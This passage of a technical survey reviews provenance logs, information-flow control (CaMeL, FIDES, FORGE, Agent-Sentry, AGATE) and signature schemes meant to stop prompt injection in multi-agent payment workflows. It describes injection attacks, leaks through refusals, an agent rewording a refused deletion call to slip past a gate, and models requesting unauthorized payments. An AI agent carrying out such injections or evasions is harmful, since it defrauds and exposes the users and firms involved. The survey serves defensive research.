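Even without an attack, many models do not reproduce their own outputs closely enough. Zhou ran nine models several times on identical prompts, with the randomness setting at zero, and measured the share of matching characters. The average ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Outputs from different models matched at 0.114 on average. Zhou suggests accepting prose with a match of at least 0.10, which is below that average, so a substituted model could often pass. A threshold of 0.146, derived elsewhere in the paper, separates models better but still produces errors.

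Replaying everything would roughly double the computing cost, so a verifier might replay only a sample. If *n* randomly chosen replays all pass, then with confidence 1 − *α* the share of outputs that would fail is at most

1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

With 50 replays and 99% confidence, the limit is 8.8%. An attacker who changed one payment in a thousand would be well within it.

### Checks before an action and logs read afterwards

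Zhou distinguishes checks that can prevent a payment from those that only help people explain it afterward. The design prevents an agent from using an unapproved tool, because the hash of the agent's tools would no longer match its certificate. It also detects changes to the log. It does not stop hostile text from entering through a tool's output, but it lets investigators trace where the text entered.

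In a test with five agents and live models, checks on certificates and permissions caught five of seven attacks, and the log's hash chain caught another. In the remaining attack, an agent with a valid certificate produced the attacker's output instead of its model's. Replay caught this, but only after the agents had finished. The whole system added about 10 milliseconds to a 60-second run.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, which verifies bills for language model use when a broker passes requests to a model provider. TokenProv relies mainly on checks after the event. The table compares it with the other designs.

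| Design | Before the action | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Malkapuram and colleagues | An agent refuses a request with a missing proof | Assessors check the chain again |
| Rajagopalan and Rao | A gate checks the signature, policy and attestations | Investigators read the log |
| Zhou | A verifier checks certificates, tools and permissions | Auditors replay outputs and trace hostile text |
| Du and colleagues | The provider checks the broker's signed request | Auditors compare the bill with the signed requests |

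A log becomes end-to-end provenance only if the payment service checks it before paying. If the bank reads the log the next morning, it may learn that B raised the amount to €4,000, but by then the money may be gone.

Later review still has legal uses. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), this requirement applies from December 2027 for one group of systems and from August 2028 for another. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

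### Events that never reach the log

Signatures and hash chains protect the records in a log, but they cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If B makes a payment and never logs it, the log is the same as if the payment had never happened, so an auditor has to compare the log with a record that the agent does not write, as Zhao recommends.

Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented law firm, which claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. To test the claim, an auditor compares the agent's log with the authorization server's list of approvals and the mail gateway's list of deliveries. Every external email has to pass through the gateway, so an agent cannot hide one by leaving it out of its own log. The gateway delivered one email for which the server had no approval, and the agent's log contained only a confirmation in its chat window. That email disproves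 the claim, provided the server's list is complete. The auditor could not reach a verdict on another email because the firm had lost an hour of the server's records.

Researchers have proposed several ways to obtain a second account:

- *HANSARD* (2026) places independent recorders at the points where agents call models and tools, send messages, write to memory or delegate work. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a deleted entry leaves a gap.
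- *Hearsay* (2026) describes a separate process that logs every request to the model and every reply. Software compares this log with the agent's own record in both directions, which exposes omissions and inventions.
- In TokenProv, both parties sign each handoff and keep a copy. If the broker leaves a call out of its accounts, the provider can send its copy directly to the auditor.

All three can miss steps. The numbered entries in *HANSARD* cover only the channels with a recorder. Du and colleagues prove their guarantees only for the evidence that the auditor receives, so a handoff can stay hidden if both parties conceal it. Zhou trusts the operator of the central log not to omit records.

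A single missing record can affect the rest of the chain. Zhou shows that if the record of A's request to B is missing, an auditor cannot trace any later output back to the employee. The auditor also cannot replay B, because no authenticated copy of its input remains.

The refusal rule in *Context Lineage Assurance* gives agents a reason to record their work, since the next agent will reject a request that lacks proof. But the rule works only if the next agent or tool checks for that proof. If B can call a payment tool that ignores the log, B can pay without leaving a record.

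### The privacy cost of records

A complete record of the invoice task could include the employee's instructions, the supplier's prices and bank details, and everything else the agents read in the inbox. If the record travels along the chain, each company that checks it may see information it does not need.

Most of these designs therefore keep the contents out of the shared log. Zhou stores only hashes and details such as the time and the agents involved. During an investigation, the parties produce the original messages, and the auditor checks them against the hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the contents and can reveal one event at a time. Its designers say they do not try to guarantee a complete log.

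A hash does not always hide a message. If an order follows a standard template and only the amount is unknown, someone with access to the log could hash the order with each plausible amount until one hash matched. Du and colleagues avoid this by using commitments, which hide even predictable contents until the owner reveals a separate secret value.

The remaining details can also be sensitive, because a competitor who sees which agents contacted each other, and when, might identify a company's suppliers. Malkapuram and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data, but they do not develop a protocol. Zhou tested a related method that lets an agent prove selected facts from its certificate without showing its full list of tools. Verification took 13.8 milliseconds, compared with 0.097 milliseconds for an ordinary certificate.

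Companies may also have to delete personal data while keeping an intact log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to do both. Its hash chain covers the decisions and the contents' hashes, but not the encrypted contents, so the operator can erase the contents after a set period without breaking the chain. An auditor could still prove that the system had allowed B's payment, but could no longer read the invoice behind it.

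## Tracking where data came from

A signed log can prove that B made a payment, but not where the account number came from. To find that out before the money moves, software has to track the data itself. The main method is information-flow control, which labels data and uses the labels to restrict what programs may do with it. Denning published its mathematical basis in 1976.

### Labels and rules

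Information-flow control works in three steps. First, ordinary software labels every value with its source when the value enters the system. Second, a result inherits the labels of everything that went into it. If a program computes *y* from the inputs *x₁* to *xₙ*, then

label(*y*) = label(*x₁*) ∪ … ∪ label(*xₙ*)

Third, a tool gate reads the labels before each action and refuses certain combinations.

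Some labels describe how much to trust a source, and others describe who may see the data. Designers can rank sources by trust and give each result the lowest rank among its inputs. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) uses five ranks, from most to least trusted: the operator's instructions, the user's input, trusted tools, untrusted tools, and the descriptions that tool providers write for their own tools. These descriptions rank last because a malicious provider can put hostile text in them.

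A rule can combine both kinds of label. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email tool that refuses to send a message outside the company if it depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. Either condition alone can be legitimate, as when an agent answers a stranger or sends confidential figures to an auditor, but an attacker who wants to steal data by email needs both.

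The labels have to stay outside the model's control. Telling a model that some text is untrusted does not stop the text from influencing it, so *HANSARD* proposes that independent recorders label text when it arrives and that nothing can change the labels afterwards.

### An account number that arrives by email

Suppose a false invoice contains the attacker's account number, and the payment tool accepts only account numbers from the supplier records.

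| Step | What happens | Label on the account number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The inbox tool returns the email to A | Email |
| 2 | A copies the number into its request to B | Email |
| 3 | B copies the number into a call to the payment tool | Email |
| 4 | The tool gate finds the wrong label and refuses the payment | Email |

The handoff from A to B is critical because the number's origin is lost if the software delivers only A's message. B then receives the number from an authenticated agent, with no record of where A got it. The software has to send the label with the number, and B's software has to attach that label to the payment call.

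If A looks up the supplier's account number in the company's records instead, the number carries the label "supplier records" and the gate allows the payment. The rule also blocks the first invoice from a genuine new supplier, whose account number exists only in an email. An employee would have to confirm the number, perhaps by telephone, and add it to the records.

### What a model does to labels

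The table relies on software being able to identify which part of a model's output came from the email. This is fairly easy for a number the model copies exactly but much harder for a summary, because any part of a model's input can affect any part of its output.

Suppose A reads ten emails and the supplier records, then writes B a paragraph about what to pay. The software could give the whole paragraph the labels of every source A read. All of B's payments would then count as depending on email, and the gate would block even a correct payment to an established supplier. Or the software could label only the passages that match a source. B could then work normally, but the labels would miss some of the email's influence. For example, a hostile email might lead A to recommend paying the wrong one of two suppliers. The account number would carry a clean label because it came from the company's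 records, even though the email had determined the choice.

*HANSARD* describes the first option as a "dependency explosion", because every token in a shared input is a possible cause of every later action. Palumbo and colleagues accept this drawback in their record of events, which links each model output to every message the model received. They explain that an unnecessary link can only cause more blocking, whereas a missing link hides part of the history from the gate.

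Better logging does not remove the problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this field, points out that software can log the steps an agent took, but determining whether a document influenced a decision requires judgment. It recommends evaluating records of steps and records of influence separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide the difference.

### CaMeL and FIDES

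Two designs from 2025 reduce the problem by controlling which text reaches the model that chooses the actions.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request but no outside documents, and it writes a short program for the task. The quarantined model reads the documents and extracts values from them but cannot call tools. A separate interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

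With CaMeL, the invoice task would work as follows:

1. The privileged model reads "pay the supplier invoices in the inbox" and writes a program that finds the invoices, extracts an amount and an account number from each, and calls the payment tool.
2. The interpreter fetches the emails and passes them to the quarantined model, which returns the amounts and account numbers.
3. The interpreter labels these values as coming from email.
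4. Before each payment, it checks the labels against the payment tool's rules.

CaMeL prevents control-flow hijacking because hostile text in an email cannot add a step to the program. As in other systems that fix the order of calls in advance, a false account number can still get through unless a rule in the fourth step forbids it.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the planning model choose its steps as the work proceeds. It labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy, and it can hide a tool's result from the planning model, which can still pass the result to another tool without reading it. If the model reads untrusted text, its whole input becomes untrusted, and the gate blocks any consequential action that follows.

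Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. According to Palumbo and colleagues, FIDES blocked the injections that would have violated its policy.

### Later results for both designs

In later tests, CaMeL failed a much larger share of legitimate tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, ran it on tasks from AgentDojo and from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. CaMeL stopped 99.3% of the attacks but completed only 31.0% of the legitimate tasks. An average run took 26.6 seconds, about six times as long as with their own system. They also cite an earlier finding that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks.

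CaMeL's design helps explain these failures. The privileged model writes the program before any model has read the documents, so it cannot plan for a task whose next step depends on what a document contains. If a supplier emails that the invoice is now on a web portal, the program has no step for visiting the portal. The 31.0% and the original 77% come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them does not measure a decline.

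Palumbo and colleagues tested the policy from FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They ran each setup five times on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. In all four setups below, the software repeated the user's request after every batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defense.

| Additional protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack | Successful attacks |
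|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The FIDES policy blocks consequential actions once untrusted text is in the model's input. Palumbo and colleagues' provenance policy instead checks each action and its arguments to determine whether the user requested the effect and whether the destination came from an acceptable source. An agent can therefore read a hostile email and still pay a supplier listed in the company's records. The agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy as under FIDES, with almost the same protection, but its completion rate on harmless tasks was still 21 percentage points lower than with no policy.

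The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even when the agent only attempts the harmful call. After Palumbo and colleagues reclassified the attempts that the gate had blocked, the attack success rates fell to 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for their own. The remaining attacks changed only the agent's final written answer, which the gate did not check.

The experiment used AgentDojo's ordinary agent, not the FIDES planner that hides untrusted results. The complete FIDES design might therefore finish more tasks than the table shows.

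### PCAS and graphs of events

The system in that experiment keeps a provenance graph, a network of events joined by arrows. Palumbo and colleagues first called the system PCAS, for Policy Compiler for Agentic Systems, and renamed it FORGE in October 2026. Surapani and colleagues also use the abbreviation PCAS, but for a Provenance-Centric Agentic System, and they cite a different paper.

In FORGE, every message, tool call and tool result is an event, and an arrow leads from it to each later event that may depend on it. Before a payment, the software follows the arrows backwards from the payment call and collects everything that could have contributed. Administrators write the rules in a logic language based on Datalog, which allows a rule to refer to itself. Two short rules are enough to spread a label:

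- An event is tainted if it reads an untrusted file.
- An event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event.

The second rule applies at every step, so hostile text can be traced through any number of agents. A chronological list of events would not work as well because, when several agents run at once, one may finish a step just before another acts without having influenced it.

In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent had to summarize a document that contained hidden instructions to send secret merger plans to an attacker. When the only defense was a warning in the agent's own instructions, it sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none, and it completed a harmless version of the task every time.

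In another test, five agents worked together to assess whether drugs cause particular health problems. An agent needed a supervisor's approval before searching a US government database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorized searches in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. Their conclusions were correct in every trial, with or without FORGE. FORGE increased the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because agents had to request approval and try again after a refusal.

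Like Rajagopalan and Rao's gate, FORGE works only if no relevant action can bypass it and administrators have written the right rules. It also needs an accurate graph.

### Agent-Sentry and the history of each argument

Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry, from March 2026, builds a graph of arguments, the individual inputs to a tool call. For each argument, it records the sources and whether the agent copied, derived or generated the value. It can therefore record different origins for a payment's amount and its account number.

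One measure, the untrusted hop depth, is the length of the longest chain of untrusted retrievals behind an argument. Each source contributes as follows, and the largest contribution is the argument's depth:

- A trusted source contributes 0.
- An untrusted retrieval contributes 1 plus the greatest depth among its own arguments.

Suppose A searches the inbox using words from the employee's request, finds the name of an attachment in an email, opens the attachment and takes an account number from it. The depth is 2, because one untrusted retrieval led to another. If A found the same number in three separate emails by searching with words from the request, the depth would be only 1, because depth measures the length of the chain of untrusted retrievals, not the number of sources.

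Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of two or more as the sign of an injection that has passed through several untrusted sources. A genuine invoice attached to an email has the same depth, so depth alone cannot identify an injection. Depth is one of 17 features in a classifier that learns from earlier runs which calls are normal.

The classifier allows a call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. The system checks ambiguous calls against a list of known values and approves a match only if the call also comes from trusted sources. A language model then judges the remaining ambiguous calls by comparing the action with the user's request.

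The results depend heavily on the test data:

| Test | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry's own benchmark, learned classifier | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, learned classifier | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, simple rules | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, simple rules fitted to the test runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the last pair of figures, but Sequeira and Iqbal tested those rules on the same runs they used to fit them, so the third row is a better guide to new tasks. The learned classifier did poorly on the older benchmarks partly because they contain only 126 legitimate runs. The users in those benchmarks also tend to leave every important detail to an untrusted file, which makes legitimate work look like an attack.

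A basic weakness of Agent-Sentry is that the model driving the agent also reports where each value came from. The software checks some of these reports, for example by searching earlier untrusted text for a value that supposedly came from the user. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that such checks reduce the dependence on the model but do not remove it. *PACE* (2026) describes an alternative in which the host software matches each of a call's arguments against its own record of values and origins. The software freezes the arguments first so that the agent cannot change them after the check.

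A fake invoice is hard to detect even with accurate records of where data came from. In Sequeira and Iqbal's example, a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains an account number new to the system. The first two stages classify the call as ambiguous, so a model then checks for text that does not belong in a bill, such as an instruction to use a different account. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that this check will not reliably catch a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one.

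### AGATE and matching copied text

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes a design that tracks where data came from without relying on the agent's account of its sources. It stores fingerprints of 12-character pieces of text from the files and web pages an agent reads. When the agent later sends data across a protected boundary, AGATE's gate searches the outgoing call for the same pieces. It separately checks whether anyone authorized the action.

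The design is meant for attacks made up of ordinary steps. In one example, maintenance instructions tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a DNS record, part of the internet's public address directory. The value is actually a server's credential, and anyone who controls the domain can read it. Reading a file and updating a record are both routine, so the software can detect the harm only by connecting the two steps.

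Zhang and colleagues collected 153 records of attack chains. Of these, 76 come from incidents and studies, 49 test different ways to deliver an attack, and 28 extend the range of attacks covered. A record can describe a refusal as well as a success. For a baseline without AGATE, they ran the 76 chains from incidents and studies once on each of two agent platforms, for a total of 152 runs.

The unmonitored delivery tests give an idea of how agents behave without protection. Agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when the text's purpose was apparent, and in 23 of 52 runs when the text looked like routine work. The two groups of runs used different scenarios and scoring methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

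Another 252 runs used AGATE, with each of 63 scenarios run twice on each platform. AGATE could block actions only on DeepSeek Harness, because the OpenCode version only recorded its findings. Twelve scenarios involved business tools, such as refunds and messages. The targeted call appeared at least once in all 12 on OpenCode, but in only two on DeepSeek Harness.

This is weaker evidence for AGATE than it seems, because the platforms also differ in other ways. A call that matched stored text was not always an attack. In one of the two scenarios on DeepSeek Harness, the agent was sending a legitimate message to the right person. In the other, AGATE refused a request to delete a mailbox permanently, and the agent rewrote the arguments and called the deletion tool, a harmless imitation, again. AGATE allowed the second call because the new wording no longer matched the stored text.

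AGATE also refused at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, with eight refusals in all. Five happened because the task required the agent to reuse text from a file, two came from mistaken matches between file names, and one correctly applied a rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the tasks the agents still completed, so these figures are not a failure rate.

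### Leaks through refusals

All these methods follow data that a tool returns. A refused call returns no data, but the agent may still learn from the refusal. Chinaei describes an agent that reads hostile text and tries to open the shadow file, where a Linux computer keeps its encrypted passwords. The gate refuses with the error "permission denied" rather than "file not found", so the agent can infer that the file exists. It then emails the attacker the words "shadow file exists". Nothing in the email came from the file, so no label connects the email to the refused call.

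Chinaei calls this pattern causality laundering and defines it by four conditions:

1. The system refuses an action.
2. A later action has an effect outside the system.
3. No returned data connects the two.
4. The later action would have been different without the refusal.

An attacker could also test a long list of file names and send out the pattern of refusals, or disguise the result by passing it through a harmless tool such as a calculator.

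The proposed defense, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), adds every refused call to the provenance graph and links it to the next call. It then blocks any call that depends on such a link. ARM blocked all three scripted attacks in a test, while a simpler system missed them all, but that system only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session. Ordinary information-flow control should also have caught the second attack, in which untrusted text passed through a formatting tool before the agent emailed it.

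Chinaei acknowledges that ARM can block harmless calls, since the link depends only on timing. Taken literally, the published algorithm could block everything after the first refusal, because each blocked call counts as a new refusal and taints the next one. This would prevent agents from recovering. In the drug-safety test, agents learned from FORGE's refusals that an approval was missing, requested it and tried again. ARM would have blocked the request for approval.

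A simpler measure is to return the same error for a forbidden file as for a missing one, much as an A2A server should not reveal whether another client's task exists. This would have prevented the leak in Chinaei's example, but the agent would not get the explanation it needs to correct an honest mistake.

### Several agents and several companies

Most of this evidence concerns one agent at a time. AgentDojo tests a single agent, and the results for CaMeL and the FIDES policy are also for single agents. Agent-Sentry's benchmark includes seven agents, but each works alone in its own field. Chinaei leaves systems with several agents to future work. In AGATE's collection, 15 of the 77 later records involve effects that spread to other agents or computers, but these records come from unmonitored runs, so they do not show whether AGATE would have stopped the spread.

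Palumbo and colleagues provide the main exceptions. Their drug-safety test had five agents, but it tracked approvals rather than hostile data. Their second case study examined OpenClaw, a personal assistant framework in which private information can pass from one agent to another through shared memory. FORGE blocked that route. None of these experiments followed a false account number through two agents to a payment.

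In all of them, one operator could also observe every agent. Suppose instead B belongs to an outside accounting firm. The company's software has labelled the account number as coming from email, but the firm's software can tell only that the message came from a client. It must either trust the whole message and let the false number through, or distrust the whole message and be unable to pay any of the client's invoices.

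The company could send signed labels along with the number, but the signature would only prove who attached them. The firm could not confirm that the company's software recorded every source. The firm may also misunderstand a label, since "supplier records" could mean a carefully checked list at one company and a spreadsheet that anyone can edit at another. More detailed labels would help, but they raise the same privacy problem as detailed logs. Surapani and colleagues found that existing audit methods do not address how to connect records held by different organizations, or how to protect privacy while doing so.

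The accounting firm could avoid relying on the company's labels by keeping its own list of confirmed accounts for each client's suppliers. B would take the supplier's name from the request and the account number from the list. Someone at the firm would have to verify every new account, and a hostile email could still lead A to name the wrong supplier.

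## Valid signatures on false claims

Labels and signed records can show who made a claim, but a person authorized to make it can still be mistaken or lie. According to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a specification for signed digital credentials, verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein".

Zhu and colleagues studied this gap using a $100 expense reimbursement. An agent receives a signed message that the expense is approved, but the company's ledger, which is the authoritative record, shows no approval. The agent cannot see the ledger. It can request the payment, ask for confirmation or do nothing.

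### Message routes, signers and tool access

The study describes such a system with three separate structures:

- The communication graph shows which agents can send messages to which others.
- The authorization hypergraph lists the groups of principals whose joint signatures authorize an action.
- The execution graph shows which agents can request an action from a tool, and whether the tool checks the proof of authorization first.

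Unlike the malicious hospital agent in the insurance prototype, an agent may be able to forward an approval but not create one. A manager who signs approvals may have no access to the payment tool.

The tool accepts a proof *π* if it meets three conditions:

Verify(*π*) = Bind(*π*) ∧ Fresh(*π*) ∧ (*Q* ⊆ *S*(*π*) for some qualified group *Q*)

Bind means that the signatures cover this claim, action and scope. Fresh means that the proof is recent enough. *S*(*π*) is the set of principals who signed, so a principal who signs twice counts once. None of the conditions involves the ledger. The freshness check covers only the age of the proof, so a recent proof can contain an approval that the manager has since withdrawn.

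### The authority cut

The authority cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. If *𝒬* is the set of qualified groups for an action, the cut is the size of the smallest group:

*κ* = min |*Q*|, for *Q* in *𝒬*

If a manager alone can approve reimbursements, the only group is {manager} and the cut is one. If any two of the manager, the accountant and the auditor can approve them, there are three groups of two and the cut is two. Requiring both the manager and the accountant also gives a cut of two, but it stops all reimbursements when either is away. Letting the finance director alone approve urgent claims would lower the cut to one, because the attacker can choose the easiest group.

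The calculation depends on four assumptions:

1. Each signer controls a separate credential, which nobody else can forge or share.
2. Honest signers do not sign unsupported false claims.
3. Compromised signers can sign any well-formed false claim.
4. The tool that checks the proof cannot look up the truth for itself.

The cut protects the payment only if every route to the payment tool passes through the check. It also doesn't measure how likely a false claim is to pass, so two signers who approve everything may offer less protection than one who reads each claim.

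### The same message in true and false worlds

Zhu and colleagues wrote each task in two versions. The agent sees the same message in both, but a hidden record supports the message's claim in one and contradicts it in the other. Because the agent can't tell the versions apart, the experiment measures how much it relies on the message. If a signature leads an agent to request more payments in both versions, the agent has become more trusting but no better at recognizing the truth.

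The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick. In one control experiment, they changed the route a message took but kept its final wording the same. None of 27 comparisons showed a clear difference of 10 percentage points or more. Results varied by model when the intermediaries could rewrite the message. The rate of false payments was 33.3 percentage points lower on one route than on another for GPT-5.4, but 6.7 points higher for Llama. The routes differed in several ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of adding a hop.

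### Requested and committed actions

In another experiment, the researchers gave each model 240 cases with a false claim and an invalid proof. They counted how often the model requested the protected action, such as a payment, and how often the tool carried it out.

| Model | Requested | Committed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
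| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column occur because the tool gate is designed to reject every invalid proof. Agents running Nemotron or Llama still requested about half of these actions, and without the gate, a tool that relied on the agent's judgment would have carried them out.

A model cannot verify a signature by reading a description of it, but it may respond to an old date. In a test of ten kinds of defective proof, only replaying an outdated proof consistently reduced requests, by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama. The visible date probably explains much of these reductions, although the test did not isolate its effect.

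The gate offers no protection once an attacker controls enough signers. A test of 80 tasks with Llama used proofs supplied under three signing policies. No false claim led to a committed action when the number of compromised signers was below the authority cut, but every false claim did when the number reached the cut.

The cut does not predict what a model will request. In another test, Nemotron requested the action for 40% to 50% of false claims even when no signer was compromised. Under the single-signer policy, Claude never requested the action for a false claim when the signer was uncompromised, but did so 40% of the time when an attacker controlled the signer.

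### How models respond to signs of authority

The evidence that models use provenance well is poor, so designers may not be able to simply tell them who made each claim. In a test of 24 tasks, Zhu and colleagues added authenticated delegation, meaning a verified identity and delegated authority to approve. Requests based on false claims rose by 33.3 to 41.7 points for Claude and by 33.3 to 37.5 points for Nemotron. Requests based on true claims rose by similar amounts, and the difference between true and false never exceeded 4.2 points.

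That test could not separate the effects of identity and authority. A later test used 60 tasks and varied only the information attached to the claim. The table shows how often models requested the action when the claim was false.

| Information attached to the claim | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Wording that asserts authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
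| Verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Outdated or out-of-scope source | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Details unrelated to authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

Verified identity had no consistent effect. It appears to have made Nemotron safer, but Nemotron's rate of acting on true claims also fell from 56.7% to zero. Nemotron reacted strongly to unrelated details too, so it may have been responding to the format. Claude never acted and Llama almost always did, so verified identity could not have made much difference to either.

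Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, found a similar weakness in open-weight models. They built 450 tasks and varied only whether a statement was labeled trusted or untrusted. Changing the label changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases when the statement conflicted with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. A conflicting statement labeled untrusted still reduced the models' support for the correct action, by about half as much as one labeled trusted.

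A valid signature can also lend credibility to claims it does not cover. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) asked agents to choose between two software packages. One publisher had falsely stated in its package description that the other package was no longer maintained. Agents chose that publisher's package in all 72 trials without a signature and in 69 of 72 with a valid one. In 36 of the signed trials, the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although it proved only who had published the package.

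Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher has standing, meaning the right to make claims about a particular subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to declare a competitor's package abandoned. A language model extracts the claim from the description, and ordinary code then checks standing without needing to know whether the claim is true. The system removes any sentence that fails the check and lets the agent choose again. When the check determined which descriptions to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices.

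Checking standing would stop a stranger's email from changing a supplier's account number. It would not stop a supplier from sending a false invoice, or a manager from approving it, because both have standing to make those claims.

### Limits of the experiments

The tasks in Zhu and colleagues' study are synthetic, so the percentages do not estimate how often real systems make false payments. All four models qualified for the tests of fixed messages and invalid proofs, but only Claude and Nemotron qualified for the test of authenticated delegation.

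Only Llama qualified for the test at the authority cut. Claude and Nemotron formatted their answers correctly in the pilot but failed the behavioral checks, which could exclude cautious models, according to the paper. Llama's perfect score below the cut is therefore not evidence that it generally refuses unauthorized actions. In the test with invalid proofs, it requested more than half of the unauthorized actions.

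The researchers also tried to test all three structures together, from the first message to the final action, but excluded the results after an audit found that intermediate agents had forwarded messages in an invalid format. The initial checks had missed this error. The study therefore contains no valid end-to-end test of a false claim that passes through intermediaries, obtains signatures and triggers a payment.

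### More signers

Requiring more signatures, the obvious remedy, can also block legitimate work. Under the two-of-three policy, Claude took the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true. It also acted on only 3.3% of false claims when two signers were compromised, so much of the apparent safety came from Claude rarely acting at all. In a separate test, Llama completed every justified action under the same kind of policy, which suggests that the amount of legitimate work blocked depends on the model and the instructions.

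A higher threshold helps only if the signers are independent. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) describes a theft from a blockchain that required five of nine signatures for withdrawals. Four of the signing keys belonged to one company, Sky Mavis. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organization that had temporarily allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December 2021, but nobody revoked the permission. An attacker who broke into Sky Mavis's systems in March 2022 therefore obtained all five signatures and stole 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

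Withdrawals required signatures from five of nine computers, so the authority cut was nominally five, but a break-in at one company was enough to authorize the theft. Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some of the computers had trouble keeping up with the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, which meant that two unavailable signers could stop all withdrawals.

Signers can also approve something false even when their keys are safe. In 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet required at least three signatures. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers had altered the web interface that the signers shared. The interface showed a routine transfer but sent a different transaction to be signed, which gave the attackers control of the wallet.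 The signers' own devices could have revealed the difference, but only in technical data that was hard to read. The attack defeated the second assumption behind the authority cut, because honest signers gave valid signatures to a transaction they did not understand.

AI signers may fail together even without an attacker. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. A standard formula converts the average correlation between their errors, *φ*, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

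*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, the nine models provide the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. The majority was correct 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. The models were answering language questions, not approving payments, but the results show why nine AI signatures should not count as nine independent checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

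Giving validators different roles may help more than adding copies of the same model. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, built a prototype in which AI validators review changes to computer infrastructure and sign their votes. A single agent approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, and a panel using one model approved 21.0%. A panel with different models and specialist roles, some with a veto, approved 0.3% of unsafe changes but also rejected 3.1% of safe ones. With different models but no specialist roles, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes.

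The median delay was 1.45 seconds with two validators and 4.12 seconds with seven, and the larger panel used about ten times as much text. He and Yu generated the 500 scenarios from templates, and the single-model panel used a compact model, which may have exaggerated the benefit of diversity. Their validators also depend on a central system for information about the current state, so even a diverse panel can approve the wrong change if that information is false.

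### A fresh check of the record

A payment tool can avoid some of these problems by reading the ledger itself just before it pays. In the reimbursement example, it would find no approval and not pay, no matter how many signers the attacker controlled. This removes the fourth assumption behind the authority cut, because the tool no longer relies only on signatures. An attacker would also have to change the ledger or interfere with the tool's access to it.

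The current record can also help an agent recover from a mistake. After 257 refusals, Zhu and colleagues gave the agents an up-to-date copy of the record, and all of them chose a safe next step.

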